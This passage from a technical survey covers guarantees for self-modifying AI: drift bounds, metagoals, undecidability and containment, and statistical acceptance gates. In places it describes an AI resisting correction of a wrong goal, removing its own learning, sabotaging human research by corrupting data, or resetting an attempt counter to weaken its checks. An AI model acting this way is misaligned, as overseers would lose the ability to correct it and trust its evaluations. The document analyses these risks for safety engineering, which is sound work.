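No practical system always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model but lets the agent be an ε-optimizer, meaning that its choice is worth at most ε less than the best one available.

Suppose the agent is an ε-optimizer on day 1, and let δ be the expected value that it loses from day t onwards because a later version has replaced the original. On day 1, discounting reduces this loss to γ^(t−1)·δ. The agent can accept it as long as the discounted loss is no more than ε. It also can't lose more than everything, so

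δ ≤ min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.9 the most the program can obtain is 10. Let ε be 0.01, a thousandth of that.

| Day | Largest expected loss from that day onwards | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 23 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 45 | 1.03 | 10% |
| 67 | 10 | 100% |

Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this bound. In their construction, each version selects the next, every version up to a certain day acts perfectly, and all later versions act as badly as possible. With these numbers, the program could behave perfectly for 66 days and then fail every day after that. Discounted to day 1, the total loss from those failures is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is below 0.01.

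The growth comes from discounting and doesn't require one error to cause a bigger one. A program that was an ε-optimizer in every situation and never modified itself would still be within 0.01 of the best on day 67. By then, the self-modifying program has replaced itself with a version that isn't an ε-optimizer. An acceptance gate could block this construction by measuring each successor's performance from the day it takes over, without discounting for the days before. But the gate would need a good estimate of the best achievable performance, which may be as hard to find as the best action.

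Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. With γ = 0.99 and the error still at a thousandth of the maximum, the bound reaches total loss at around day 690 instead of day 67. A designer who makes a system short-sighted to simplify its calculations therefore also shortens the period over which its initial quality is informative about its successors.

The bound also limits only the expected loss. If some event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening tomorrow, the program can adopt a successor that responds to it as badly as possible. If the event happened, the program would lose 9 of the 10 available, but the expected loss is only 0.009. This may be acceptable for an ordinary performance target, but not for a limit that must never fail.

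Tětek and colleagues get a different result for agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs about the environment or the wrong discount factor. Such an agent never adopts a version that it considers worse, so self-modification adds nothing to its losses, and the bounds on those losses don't grow with time. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent whose utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 out of a possible 10. If its probabilities are off by at most 0.01 at each step, the bound is about 1.65.

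A loss that doesn't grow can still be very large. Suppose the designers intended a discount factor of 0.99 and the program uses 0.9. The program then gives the first seven days more weight than all later days combined, and may sacrifice nearly everything later for a gain in the first week. Tětek and colleagues' formula gives a worst-case loss of about 87 out of a possible 100, whether or not the program can modify itself.

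Setting ε to zero recovers the theorem for realistic agents, but only "almost surely", meaning that any exceptions have zero probability. No exceptions remain if the agent considers every event possible, as Everitt and colleagues assume. But an agent that wrongly considers some event impossible has no reason to avoid a successor that would handle that event badly.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will deteriorate this much. Their model also has no operators who could step in. But a guarantee has to cover the worst case, and the result shows that an almost perfectly rational system is not automatically almost perfectly stable. A later section covers the separate, empirical question of how much language-model agents drift in practice.

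### Goals about changing goals

Designers could also try to make stability one of the system's goals. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) proposes "metagoals", which govern how the system may change its other goals. He doubts that immutable code or guardrails would constrain a system of human-level intelligence or above, because it could work around the fixed parts, or persuade or bribe others to change them.

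One metagoal aims at stability. Let G(t) be the system's goals at time t, and let d measure the distance between two sets of goals. After every interval of length N, the system tries to satisfy

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N)), with c less than 1.

Each change to the goals must be less than c times the size of the last. Suppose the spending program first raises its daily limit by €50, and c is 0.9. The next rise must be below €45, the one after that below €40.50, and so on. The rises shrink towards zero, but they can add up to almost 50/(1 − 0.9) = €500. The daily limit therefore settles, possibly close to €1,500. A designer who cares about the original limit has to restrict the size of the first change as well as c.

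Goertzel's argument that the system will reach a stable condition relies on the contraction mapping theorem. If F describes how the system's state changes over a longer interval, the theorem requires

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y) for all states x and y.

Applying F repeatedly then leads to the same fixed point from any starting state. Because real systems involve chance, Goertzel applies this to probability distributions over states and requires only that F contract distances on average.

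But shrinking steps within one history don't necessarily bring two histories closer together. Suppose one copy of the program starts with a limit of €1,000 and another with €2,000, and each raises its limit by €50, then €25, then €12.50, and so on. Both satisfy the metagoal with c = 0.6, but their limits approach €1,100 and €2,100, which are as far apart as when they started. The metagoal alone therefore doesn't give F the property the theorem needs.

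Goertzel lists seven ways his argument might fail. For example, the metagoal may be too weak compared with the system's other goals, or noise from the environment may outweigh it. Rare extreme events may dominate the average, and later modifications may erode the metagoal itself. The measure of distance may also miss something important. He considers versions in which the system can revise the metagoal and even the measure, provided that these revisions shrink too. This makes the result harder to trust, because a large change might count as small under a revised measure. He addresses this by analysing everything with a fixed measure that the system never uses, but he doesn't show that changes that shrink by the system's own measure also shrink by the fixed one.

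Another metagoal lets goals go on changing at a limited pace, with d(G(t+N), G(t)) ≤ k. In this case Goertzel uses Schauder's theorem, which has three main conditions:

- Compactness: the system's possible states stay within a limited range, in the sense that a finite set of examples comes close to all of them.
- Convexity: a weighted average of two possible states is also a possible state.
- Continuity: a small change in the present state leads to only a small change in the next one.

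A "state" is a probability distribution over what the system may do during an interval, so a sudden decision needn't violate continuity. If the conditions hold, F leaves at least one state unchanged, called a fixed point. The theorem doesn't imply that the system will reach it. For example, the rule that turns x into −x for numbers from −1 to 1 meets all three conditions and leaves 0 unchanged, but a system that starts at 1 alternates between 1 and −1 forever. Goertzel expects the system to find an approximate fixed point by searching through simulated versions of itself, a search that may need enormous computing power.

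Even at such a fixed point, the goals may keep changing, and small permitted changes can add up to a large one. Goertzel accepts this because he thinks some evolution of goals is desirable. He says he has only sketched his proofs and is looking for ways to bias a system's development, not for absolute guarantees. He also suggests a hybrid in which a system that keeps failing to achieve its goals may change them faster, and one that can't survive or grow under either metagoal may set both aside. Under this hybrid, a company that relies on the spending limit would have the least protection when the limit was hardest to keep.

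### Declining to build a successor

A system that wants to preserve its goals may choose not to build a successor if it can't tell what goals the successor would have. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this is likely. People worry that an AI more capable than they are could pursue goals that conflict with theirs, and Salib applies the same reasoning to an AI that is considering creating a more capable AI.

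An AI could copy its own objective into its successor, which seems to give it an advantage over people, but Salib gives two reasons why this may not work. One is that the copy could turn the successor into a competitor. If the objective rewards an AI only for the paper clips it makes itself, a successor with the same objective gets credit only for its own paper clips, so the two compete for steel.

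An AI and its successor could share a single objective that counts the output of both. But training may have given the AI a goal that differs from its written objective, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each. During training there were always more chests than keys. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, the AI collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. In the same way, an AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal, and its successor might come to value casting it. The successor would make more paper clips but still fail by the first AI's standards. The first AI can't simply copy its learned goal into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of parameters that nobody yet knows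 how to interpret.

This problem differs from the Löbian obstacle, which arises even when the successor's goals are known. Everitt and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the agent knows the effects of each modification.

Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it learns to recognise the danger, improve AI, and align the improved system. He expects recognising the danger to be easiest, since the AI only has to understand that a more capable system might have other goals. Improving AI also takes expertise in machine learning. Alignment, or making sure that the improved system has the intended goals, should be hardest, because aligned systems are probably a small fraction of the capable systems one could build. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their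 way". If alignment is easier than he thinks, AIs could improve themselves without this fear, but people would probably have solved alignment too.

The argument is weak where it infers that an AI that fears a successor will refuse to build one. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 100 units of its goal without a successor, 300 through a successor that shares the goal, and none through one that doesn't. Building the successor is worthwhile if the chance that it shares the goal is above one third. If the AI expects people to replace it soon anyway, and so to achieve only 30 units on its own, a chance above one tenth is enough. Salib also acknowledges that some improvements are less risky for the AI, such as running the same program on faster hardware.

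Competition could push AIs into improving themselves even if each of them would rather not. Salib thinks they might cooperate better than people do, because there may be only a few of them and they might be able to inspect one another's code. He adds that they might also obstruct human research by corrupting data or adding bugs. An AI that did this would be refusing to modify itself, but it would still be breaking almost any bounds its designers had set.

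The argument also applies only to systems that modify themselves to serve their own goals. Salib sets aside narrow AI tools that people use to improve AI and that have no model of their own goals. An agent that rewrites its prompts because its designers told it to may never consider the risk to its goals. His reasoning plausibly describes one incentive, but engineers couldn't rely on it as a safeguard.

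### When the preserved goal is wrong

The argument for goal preservation applies to bad goals as well as good ones. Suppose someone at the company types €10,000 instead of €1,000 as the daily limit in the spending program's utility function. The program can now pay every invoice on time, which scores 1 a day, or 10 in total. With the correct limit it could pay only 80 per cent of them on time, which is worth 8 under its present utility function. A realistic agent will therefore treat the correction as a loss of 2. The same calculation that earlier led it to keep the correct limit now leads it to keep the error, because the calculation doesn't include what the company meant.

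Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist if its designers specified the utility function incorrectly and try to change it. The better a system is at preserving its goals, the more important it is that those goals were right at the start, or that people can replace them without the system's cooperation. Goal misgeneralization makes this worse, since a trained system may preserve a goal that nobody wrote down.

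A system that preserves its goals can also remove features that designers included to correct mistakes. Some systems learn their utility function gradually from experience. Everitt and colleagues warn that if the function changes as the agent learns, a realistic agent will prefer to modify itself so that it stops learning, because any later revision is a change for the worse by its present utility function. Learning systems also often try actions at random so that they don't get stuck with a false picture of the world. Each trial lowers expected utility according to the agent's current picture, so the agent may remove the random trials too.

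Stuart Russell and colleagues have suggested making the machine uncertain about its goal. It would try to do what people want without assuming it already knows what that is. An attempt to correct it or switch it off would then be evidence about what people want, so the machine would have a reason to allow the attempt. But this reason weakens as the machine becomes more certain, and a machine confident of a €10,000 limit would again have an incentive to resist the correction.

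## What undecidability rules out

Engineers who can't rely on a system's goals need another way to judge each new version. Ideally they would have a checker that correctly determines, in finite time, whether any given program stays within the allowed region. Computability theory, which studies what problems a computer can solve, shows that no such checker can exist. Engineers don't need a checker that works for every program, though, since they can choose which programs to allow. The result therefore doesn't show that guaranteeing the safety of a general or self-modifying AI is impossible, although some writers conclude that it does.

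### Rice's theorem

Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that runs it on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. That program would loop forever if the prediction was "halts" and stop if it was "runs forever", so either prediction would be wrong.

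The same difficulty affects the spending program. Consider a version with two lines:

1. Run program T on input I.
2. When T finishes, pay a supplier €5,000.

This version breaks the €1,000 limit if and only if T halts on I. A checker that could tell, for every program, whether it breaks the limit would therefore solve the halting problem, because running the checker on these two lines would show whether T halts on I.

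In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every non-trivial semantic property of programs. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide such a property for all programs. The theorem doesn't apply to non-semantic properties such as "has at most fifty lines".

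Undecidability means that no one method answers the question for every T and I, but an algorithm can still give the right answer for a single program. Suppose T searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. Whether such a number exists has been an open question since 1742, so nobody knows whether the two-line program will ever pay. Yet some algorithm gives the right answer for this program, because either "always print *safe*" or "always print *unsafe*" is correct. Nobody knows which, but a proof about prime numbers could settle it.

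Even a checker that may decline to answer cannot approve every safe program if it is sound, meaning that it never approves an unsafe one. If a sound checker eventually approved every safe program, someone could run it on any program while simulating that program on more and more inputs for more and more steps. Either the checker would approve the program or the simulation would reach a payment that breaks the limit. This would decide every case, which is impossible. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends this result to gatekeepers for AI agents, and to behaviour beyond a program's inputs and outputs.

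### The argument against containment

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the halting problem to a machine far more intelligent than any human. They define a function Harm(R, D), which decides whether program R will harm people when its input D is the state of the world. A second function, Control(R, D), lets R run if and only if it would do no harm. They construct a program that runs an arbitrary program T on an input I and afterwards carries out a harmful operation. It reaches that operation only if T halts, so a Harm function that gave the right answer for every program of this kind would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Neither function can therefore exist in general.

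To connect this with superintelligence, they assume that R can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and that R's language contains an operation that harms people. They conclude that containment is incomputable.

Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment requires Control to block every harmful run and allow every harmless one, so a controller that blocks all harmful runs and a few harmless ones doesn't qualify. They infer that, in practice, any method for deciding whether a machine is harmful will have a positive error rate. But all the errors could be rejections of harmless programs, with no harmful program accepted.

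The assumption about computing power is also not enough to support their conclusion. Suppose the spending program contains an interpreter that can run any other program, but it makes a payment only after checking that the amount fits within what remains of the day's €1,000. The program can simulate any Turing machine, and its language includes an operation for paying. A short proof still shows that it stays within the limit, because nothing the interpreter computes can bypass the check. The two-line program was hard to judge because it paid as soon as the simulation ended, without a check.

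A guard that acts while the program runs can avoid the undecidable question. For example, a bank can refuse the €5,000 payment without knowing beforehand whether T will halt. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* reports that Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider found that checks made before a program runs can enforce only decidable policies, while monitors that watch it run are less limited.

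Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their result rules out only a single algorithm that works in every case, and that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those used in train scheduling. They dismiss such restrictions for superintelligence because a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty would need a general programming language and the state of the world as its input. Their theorem does not establish this claim, which is a judgement about what useful machines need, though it may be right for a goal as broad as preventing all harm to people.

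An example from Alfonseca and colleagues shows how much of an undecidable problem can still be solved. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes the most symbols possible for its number of states before halting. No algorithm identifies busy beavers of every size, but they note that this means only that the method must become more complex without limit as the machines grow. The five-state case was open when they wrote. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge produced a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine that halts runs for more than 47,176,870 steps.

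Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* draws the stronger conclusion that complete control over superintelligent AI is impossible, and gives the argument by Alfonseca and colleagues as one of five reasons. She uses "complete control" to mean that people can fully predict the AI's actions and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. But enforcing many requirements, such as the spending limit, doesn't depend on fully predicting the AI's actions. Her conclusion is more convincing for requirements that nobody can enforce without predicting consequences, such as never contributing to a war.

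### Whether safety survives the next change

Gumbau Mezquita's 2026 preprint extends Rice's theorem to systems that modify themselves. In the static part, which concerns a fixed system, Gumbau Mezquita argues that no verifier can be sound, approve every safe system and work quickly. The dynamic part concerns whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification.

Every program has a number, called its index. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a computable function Φ that takes the index of the current version and returns the index of the next. Given a safety property P, a program keeps its status under Φ if it and its next version both have P or both lack it. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem is that, for a broad class of functions Φ, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it keeps its status.

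The proof applies Rice's theorem to a new property, "keeps its status under Φ". The property is semantic if any two programs with the same behaviour have successors under Φ that behave the same as each other. If it is also non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others don't, then it is undecidable.

For example, suppose the present spending program makes no payments but, on request, displays a note naming a program T and an input I. Φ reads the note and writes a two-line program that runs T on I and then pays €5,000. The present version clearly stays within the limit, but the next version does so if and only if T never halts on I. So even someone who knows the present version and Φ completely has no general method for deciding whether the next version will stay within the limit.

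The theorem needs a small change before it applies to spending limits. As stated, it requires that a program that never produces output lack the property P, but such a program never overspends, so it has P when P means staying within a spending limit. The proof still works without this requirement, provided that some programs keep their status and others don't.

From this theorem Gumbau Mezquita derives what he calls a dichotomy between safety and generality. It makes two claims:

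- Even when the present version is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be.
- An algorithm can certify lasting safety only if the system eventually stops changing what it does, and such a system is narrow rather than general.

Neither claim follows from the theorem. His own example refutes the first. There, P is the property of giving an answer for every input, and Φ produces a program that can answer only input 0. If the present version has P, its successor doesn't, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is right every time. The theorem does apply to this Φ, but only because no algorithm can decide in general whether the present version has P, and the first claim applies only when we already know that it does. The first claim holds for some functions Φ, as the example with the note shows, but not for all those the theorem covers.

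### A system that keeps changing and stays within bounds

The second claim fails for a system that adopts only successors from a class already proved safe. Suppose each version of the spending program has two parts. The first, the chooser, decides which invoices to pay. It may use any code to do so, but its language has no instructions for making payments or altering the ledger. The second part is the same in every version, and pays the chosen invoice only if the day's total stays within €1,000.

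The acceptance gate can decide whether a proposed version belongs to this class by reading the version's text. One proof, written in advance, shows that every member of the class stays within the limit. If the first version is in the class and the gate accepts only members, every later version also stays within the limit, by the induction described at the beginning. The program can still replace its chooser every night, perhaps after training on that day's invoices, and never settle into a final pattern of behaviour.

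Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that his theorem may not apply if designers allow only a fixed set of safe transformations, though he adds that this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. But his second claim fails even when all the theorem's conditions hold. Suppose programs answer numbered questions, and P requires the answer to question 0 to be 0. At each step, Φ adds 1 to every answer from question 2 onwards. If the answer to question 1 is 5, Φ also changes the answer to question 0 to 1. Φ therefore makes some programs lose P, as the theorem requires. But a program that starts by answering 0 to everything keeps answering 0 to questions 0 and 1, so it always has P, even though its other answers change at every step.

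For the spending limit, the restricted class still contains every pattern of payments that respects the limit, and leaves out only some ways of programming it. Any program that keeps the limit can be rewritten so that each payment instruction becomes a proposal to the fixed code. The fixed code will approve every proposal, so the new program will pay exactly the same invoices. This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because the gate only has to recognise one program for each safe pattern, not every program that produces it. Compilers make a similar trade-off when they reject programs that break their rules about data types. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) describes this as trading flexibility for reliability.

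The system can't act in ways its designers haven't covered. It can't start using a credit card, for instance, until someone extends the fixed code to card payments. This restriction is a small problem for a program that pays invoices, but a general assistant might need new tools every day, and each would need its own limit.

For other properties, the class must leave out behaviour as well as code. Suppose the company requires the program to answer every input, and the gate accepts only programs from a class whose members all do so. Someone can list the members as p₁, p₂, p₃, and so on, and write a program that, given the number n, runs pₙ on n and adds 1 to its answer. This program also answers every input, but it differs from each pₙ on input n, so no member of the class behaves the same way. Any class that a gate can recognise therefore leaves out some behaviour that meets the requirement.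 The company can avoid the problem by having the program refuse any invoice it has not decided by a deadline, but it then loses any decision that would have taken longer.

### Supervisors that need supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita argues that using another AI to judge the modifications moves the problem to that AI. A supervisor able to understand everything a general AI might do must also be a general AI. If it modifies itself too, nobody can certify in general that it will remain a good supervisor. Adding more supervisors still leaves the last one in any finite chain unverified.

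This is a serious objection to relying on a chain of self-modifying AIs. It doesn't apply to a gate that reads a program's text, or to a fixed proof checker like the one described earlier, because neither has to determine everything the program might do. The chain can end with a small program that never changes and that people have verified directly.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any simpler verifier examines only a finite part of a system's behaviour, so the system could behave well in every case examined and badly in another. In his theorem, however, he defines a verifier as something that judges a system by its behaviour on finitely many inputs, which describes testing but not proof.

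### Machines that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI meets a given specification, but they stress that this result concerns arbitrary AIs. They propose building systems from a finite set of parts that provably have the desired property and operations that provably preserve it. Engineers could combine these into infinitely many systems with that property without solving the general problem.

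Melo and colleagues also want every system to be guaranteed to halt. An ordinary feed-forward neural network always halts because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. If its inputs have L bits, a computer could in principle check all 2ᴸ of them, but for 28-by-28-pixel black-and-white images, there are about 10²³⁶ possible inputs, too many to check in practice. They therefore recommend running a "judge" on each output and replacing any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The halting requirement ensures that the judge always receives an output.

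An agent that calls such a network in a loop may run forever even though each call finishes. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps, and a utility function with a time penalty that eventually outweighs any reward. The counter is the better safeguard because the penalty works only if the system acts to maximise that function.

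A program that always halts can still have undecidable properties, contrary to Melo and colleagues' claim that if halting is decidable for a system, its other non-trivial properties are decidable too. For example, a program could receive a number n, run T on I for n steps, and pay €5,000 if T has finished by then. It halts for every n, but deciding whether any n makes it overspend requires deciding whether T halts on I. Their neural network example avoids this problem because it also fixes the input length. A counter that limits the system's total running time has the same effect, since a program that takes at most a million steps can read only a limited amount of input.

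Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita infers that even if people can check a halting machine on one computer, they have no general method for certifying safety on every finite computer. That is a sound objection to a universal method, but a company needs assurance only for the computers it uses. A proof about one program can also cover computers of all sizes. The comparison with €1,000 works the same way whatever the size of the memory, and if the memory runs out, the program can refuse to pay.

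Even a decidable question can take far too long to answer in practice. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, study agents that combine a fixed language model with a general computing device. They show that no algorithm can predict in general whether such an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. With limits on context, values and running time, the problem becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and nobody knows a fast method for all such problems. Melo and colleagues make a similar point about states. A computer with one megabit of memory has about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and they would prefer systems with closer to 2⁸⁰.

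These results concern the hardest cases, and engineers can design systems that are easier to check. Verifying the fixed payment code, for example, doesn't require examining 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. But language-model agents in their usual form are not designed to be easier to check, so the objection is stronger for them.

Franco and Gershenson also show that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. For example, two programs might each spend no more than €1,000 a day but together spend €2,000 from an account with a €1,000 limit. Melo and colleagues' approach therefore requires a proof for each way of combining parts, as well as for the parts.

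### Bounds that no modification can break

A few bounds hold without anyone checking the system's modifications or monitoring its actions. *Bounding the impact of AGI* (Kornai, 2014) considers an AI that wants to square the circle, which means constructing a square with exactly the area of a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Mathematicians have proved this impossible, so the AI will fail whatever its goals are and however it rewrites its code.

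Rice's theorem applies only to properties that some programs have and others lack. It doesn't prevent a proof that a program will never square the circle, because no program can. Some programs do overspend, so no theorem about all programs can rule overspending out. Engineers have to prevent it by choosing programs that don't overspend or by adding a guard.

Some bounds of this kind apply to a method rather than a result, so they do little to constrain a system that can find another method. Kornai calculates that choosing the best 500 of 1,000 books by comparing every possible selection would take more than 10²⁸⁹ seconds at a billion selections per second. No amount of self-modification makes that search practical. But if the value of a selection is the sum of the values of its books, an AI could sort the books by value and keep the top 500 in a fraction of a second.

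Cryptography offers a more useful example. If someone encrypts a message with a random key as long as the message and never reuses the key, an AI that sees only the encrypted text can learn nothing about the message except its length, however intelligent the AI becomes. But it could still steal the key or persuade someone to reveal it.

Kornai prefers bounds that rest on short proofs, because long ones can hide mistakes. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the gap in it. One computer-checked proof of a basic theorem about finite groups has 350 lines, while the proof of a much deeper theorem has about 170,000. The same preference makes sense for proofs about a particular AI system, and is another reason to put the system's limits in a few lines of fixed code.

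Kornai's larger aim is to bind AI to morality in the same way. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that any agent that acts with a purpose and reasons about its actions contradicts itself unless it respects the freedom and well-being of others. Kornai suggests that a formal proof of this argument would apply to every sufficiently rational AI. He acknowledges that nobody has produced such a proof, that an AI might not recognise people as agents, and that people often live with contradictions in their beliefs. The last difficulty is the most damaging for a guarantee, because an AI that contradicts itself about morality can still harm people, whereas an AI can't square the circle even if it rejects the theorem.

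## Accepting changes on statistical evidence

A few lines of fixed code can enforce a spending limit, but they can't determine whether a new version of a language-model agent gives better answers than the old one. Nobody knows how to prove such an improvement either, so engineers run both versions on a sample of tasks and keep the new one if it does better. A statistical gate makes this comparison stricter by accepting a change only if the results would be unlikely if the change were not an improvement. Any such gate will sometimes be wrong, and it may test thousands of changes as a system modifies itself, so a useful guarantee has to cover the whole run.

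### How small errors add up

As an earlier example showed, a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per rewrite grows to about 63 per cent over a thousand rewrites. A gate with a one-in-a-million chance of accepting each bad change reaches the same figure after a million independent bad changes. Most tests are far less strict. At the customary 5 per cent error rate, 14 useless proposals make a false acceptance more likely than not.

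Searching for improvements makes the problem worse. If the spending program tries 20 new rules on the same 100 invoices, and each rule really handles 80 per cent of invoices correctly, the best of them will typically score about 87 per cent by chance. A gate that relies only on this score will measure a seven-point improvement where there is none, so it needs to test the best rule on fresh invoices.

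Losses can also add up without any test going wrong. Regulators often approve a new treatment if it is "non-inferior", meaning that it is worse than the existing one by no more than a small margin. Each new treatment in a series can be worse than the last by up to that margin, and statisticians call the resulting decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied this problem for medical prediction models that manufacturers keep updating, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. If a model detects 90 per cent of tumours and each update is allowed to lower that rate by one percentage point, ten correctly approved updates can bring it down to 80 per cent.

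In their simulations, bio-creep regularly occurred under approval policies without error-rate guarantees. Two policies that controlled error rates also controlled bio-creep, while approving beneficial changes nearly as often. Later gates for self-improving AI use the same two basic strategies of limiting either the chance of any bad approval or the proportion of approvals that are bad.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

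*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach, replacing the proof that the original Gödel machine requires before each rewrite with a statistical certificate. The current version and a candidate attempt the same tasks, drawn at random from a declared distribution, and receive scores between 0 and 1. The candidate's true gain is its average score over the whole distribution minus the current version's. The gate can only estimate this gain from the sampled tasks. A false acceptance means adopting a candidate whose true gain is zero or negative.

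The designers set one error budget for the system's entire life, say 5 per cent, and divide it among the attempts. One way is to allow attempt k an error of

α(k) = 0.05/[k(k + 1)].

The first attempt gets 0.025, the second about 0.0083 and the tenth about 0.00045. Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first K allowances add up to 0.05 × (1 − 1/(K + 1)). This total stays below 0.05 however many attempts the system makes. The guarantee then follows in three steps:

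1. Whatever happened before attempt k, the chance that the gate accepts a candidate that is no improvement is at most α(k).
2. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances.
3. The chance of ever making a false acceptance is therefore at most α(1) + α(2) + α(3) + …, which is 0.05.

The second step is the union bound, which holds whether or not the events are independent. This matters for a self-modifying system because each accepted change influences what the system proposes next. The proposer may study every earlier result before choosing a candidate, but it must not see the data for the current test.

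If the score and the task distribution stay the same, and the system installs exactly the version that passed, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that all accepted changes are real improvements. The system may still never improve, since a gate that rejects every change also satisfies this guarantee.

The evaluator has to be in the protected layer, along with the test data, the code that issues certificates and the record of the budget. Failed and interrupted attempts use up their allowance too. If the program could reset the attempt counter by restarting, every restart would give it a new first attempt with an allowance of 0.025. After 100 restarts, the chance of a false acceptance could be as high as 92 per cent. A certificate also does not permit changes to the evaluator itself, and Wu and colleagues say such changes need a separate argument.

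### The price of evidence

Stricter tests need more data. For a test that makes a fixed number of comparisons, Wu and colleagues show that it is enough to have

n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²,

where μ is the true gain and β is the chance of missing it. For a gain of 0.02 and a 90 per cent chance of accepting the change, the schedule above gives these figures:

| Attempt | Permitted error | Comparisons that suffice |
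|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 59,000 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 92,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000005 | 158,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000000000005 | 249,000 |

The millionth attempt needs only about four times as much data as the first, because the amount required depends on the logarithm of the permitted error. The size of the gain has a much larger effect. Under the formula, detecting a gain of 0.002 at the first attempt requires 5.9 million comparisons. Other tests may need fewer, but all of them need many comparisons to confirm a small improvement.

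Checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they look good would invalidate this test, but a different method, the e-value, allows it. The e-value works like a bet against the claim that the candidate is no improvement. The gate starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes, say, a fifth of its money on each comparison. The money grows by 20 per cent if the candidate wins the comparison outright and shrinks by 20 per cent if it loses. When the candidate is no better than the current version, the bet isn't favourable, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.025, the gate accepts the candidate once it has 40 units, which takes 21 wins in a row or a longer run of mixed results.

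Wu and colleagues tested their gate on a small problem where they could calculate every true gain. In 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds, a program chose how finely to divide a curve when estimating the area under it. When the program adopted any change that looked better on eight sample tasks, 76.5 per cent of runs included at least one harmful change. With the error budget, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent, though this took almost nine times as many evaluations. But a gate that tested each change at the 5 per cent level, with no overall budget, also made no errors and needed fewer evaluations.

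In a second set of simulations, the overall budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, so it averted almost no harm. Where the largest available gain was 0.10, it also cut the number of real improvements accepted per run from about 1.3 to 0.3. The budget provides a guarantee that separate tests lack, but these experiments don't show that it leads to better systems.

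The one demonstration on a trained neural network lasted only two rounds. In each round, a simple search procedure trained three copies of the current image classifier at different preset learning rates and picked the copy that scored best in development. The gate then compared that copy with the current classifier on 25,000 randomly drawn images. It accepted the copy from the first round, which gained about 12 points, and rejected the one from the second, which had looked slightly better in development but showed no gain in the test. Wu and colleagues no longer count several results from earlier learning experiments as certified improvements, because the recorded bounds don't support them.

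### Limiting the share of bad updates

An error budget that covers a system's whole lifetime can make a gate so strict that it accepts almost nothing. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead uses a gate called TRUST, which limits the false evolution rate, the expected share of accepted updates that lose at least a tolerated amount ε. If a system accepts 20 updates and two of them lose at least ε, the share for that run is 10 per cent.

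The gate starts with a budget q for this rate and uses part of it in each round. After R accepted updates, an error allowance of α uses α/(R + 1). If q = 0.30 is divided equally among 30 rounds, each round uses 0.01. The allowance is therefore 0.01 before the first acceptance and 0.06 after five, subject to a ceiling. The gate can be more lenient after a series of acceptances because one more mistake would be a smaller share of all accepted updates.

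A bad update that is the sixth one accepted can add at most one sixth to the final share of bad updates, since later acceptances only increase the total. The chance of accepting it is at most α, so its expected contribution is at most α/6, which is the amount that round counts against the limit q. The amounts for all rounds never add up to more than q, so the false evolution rate never exceeds q.

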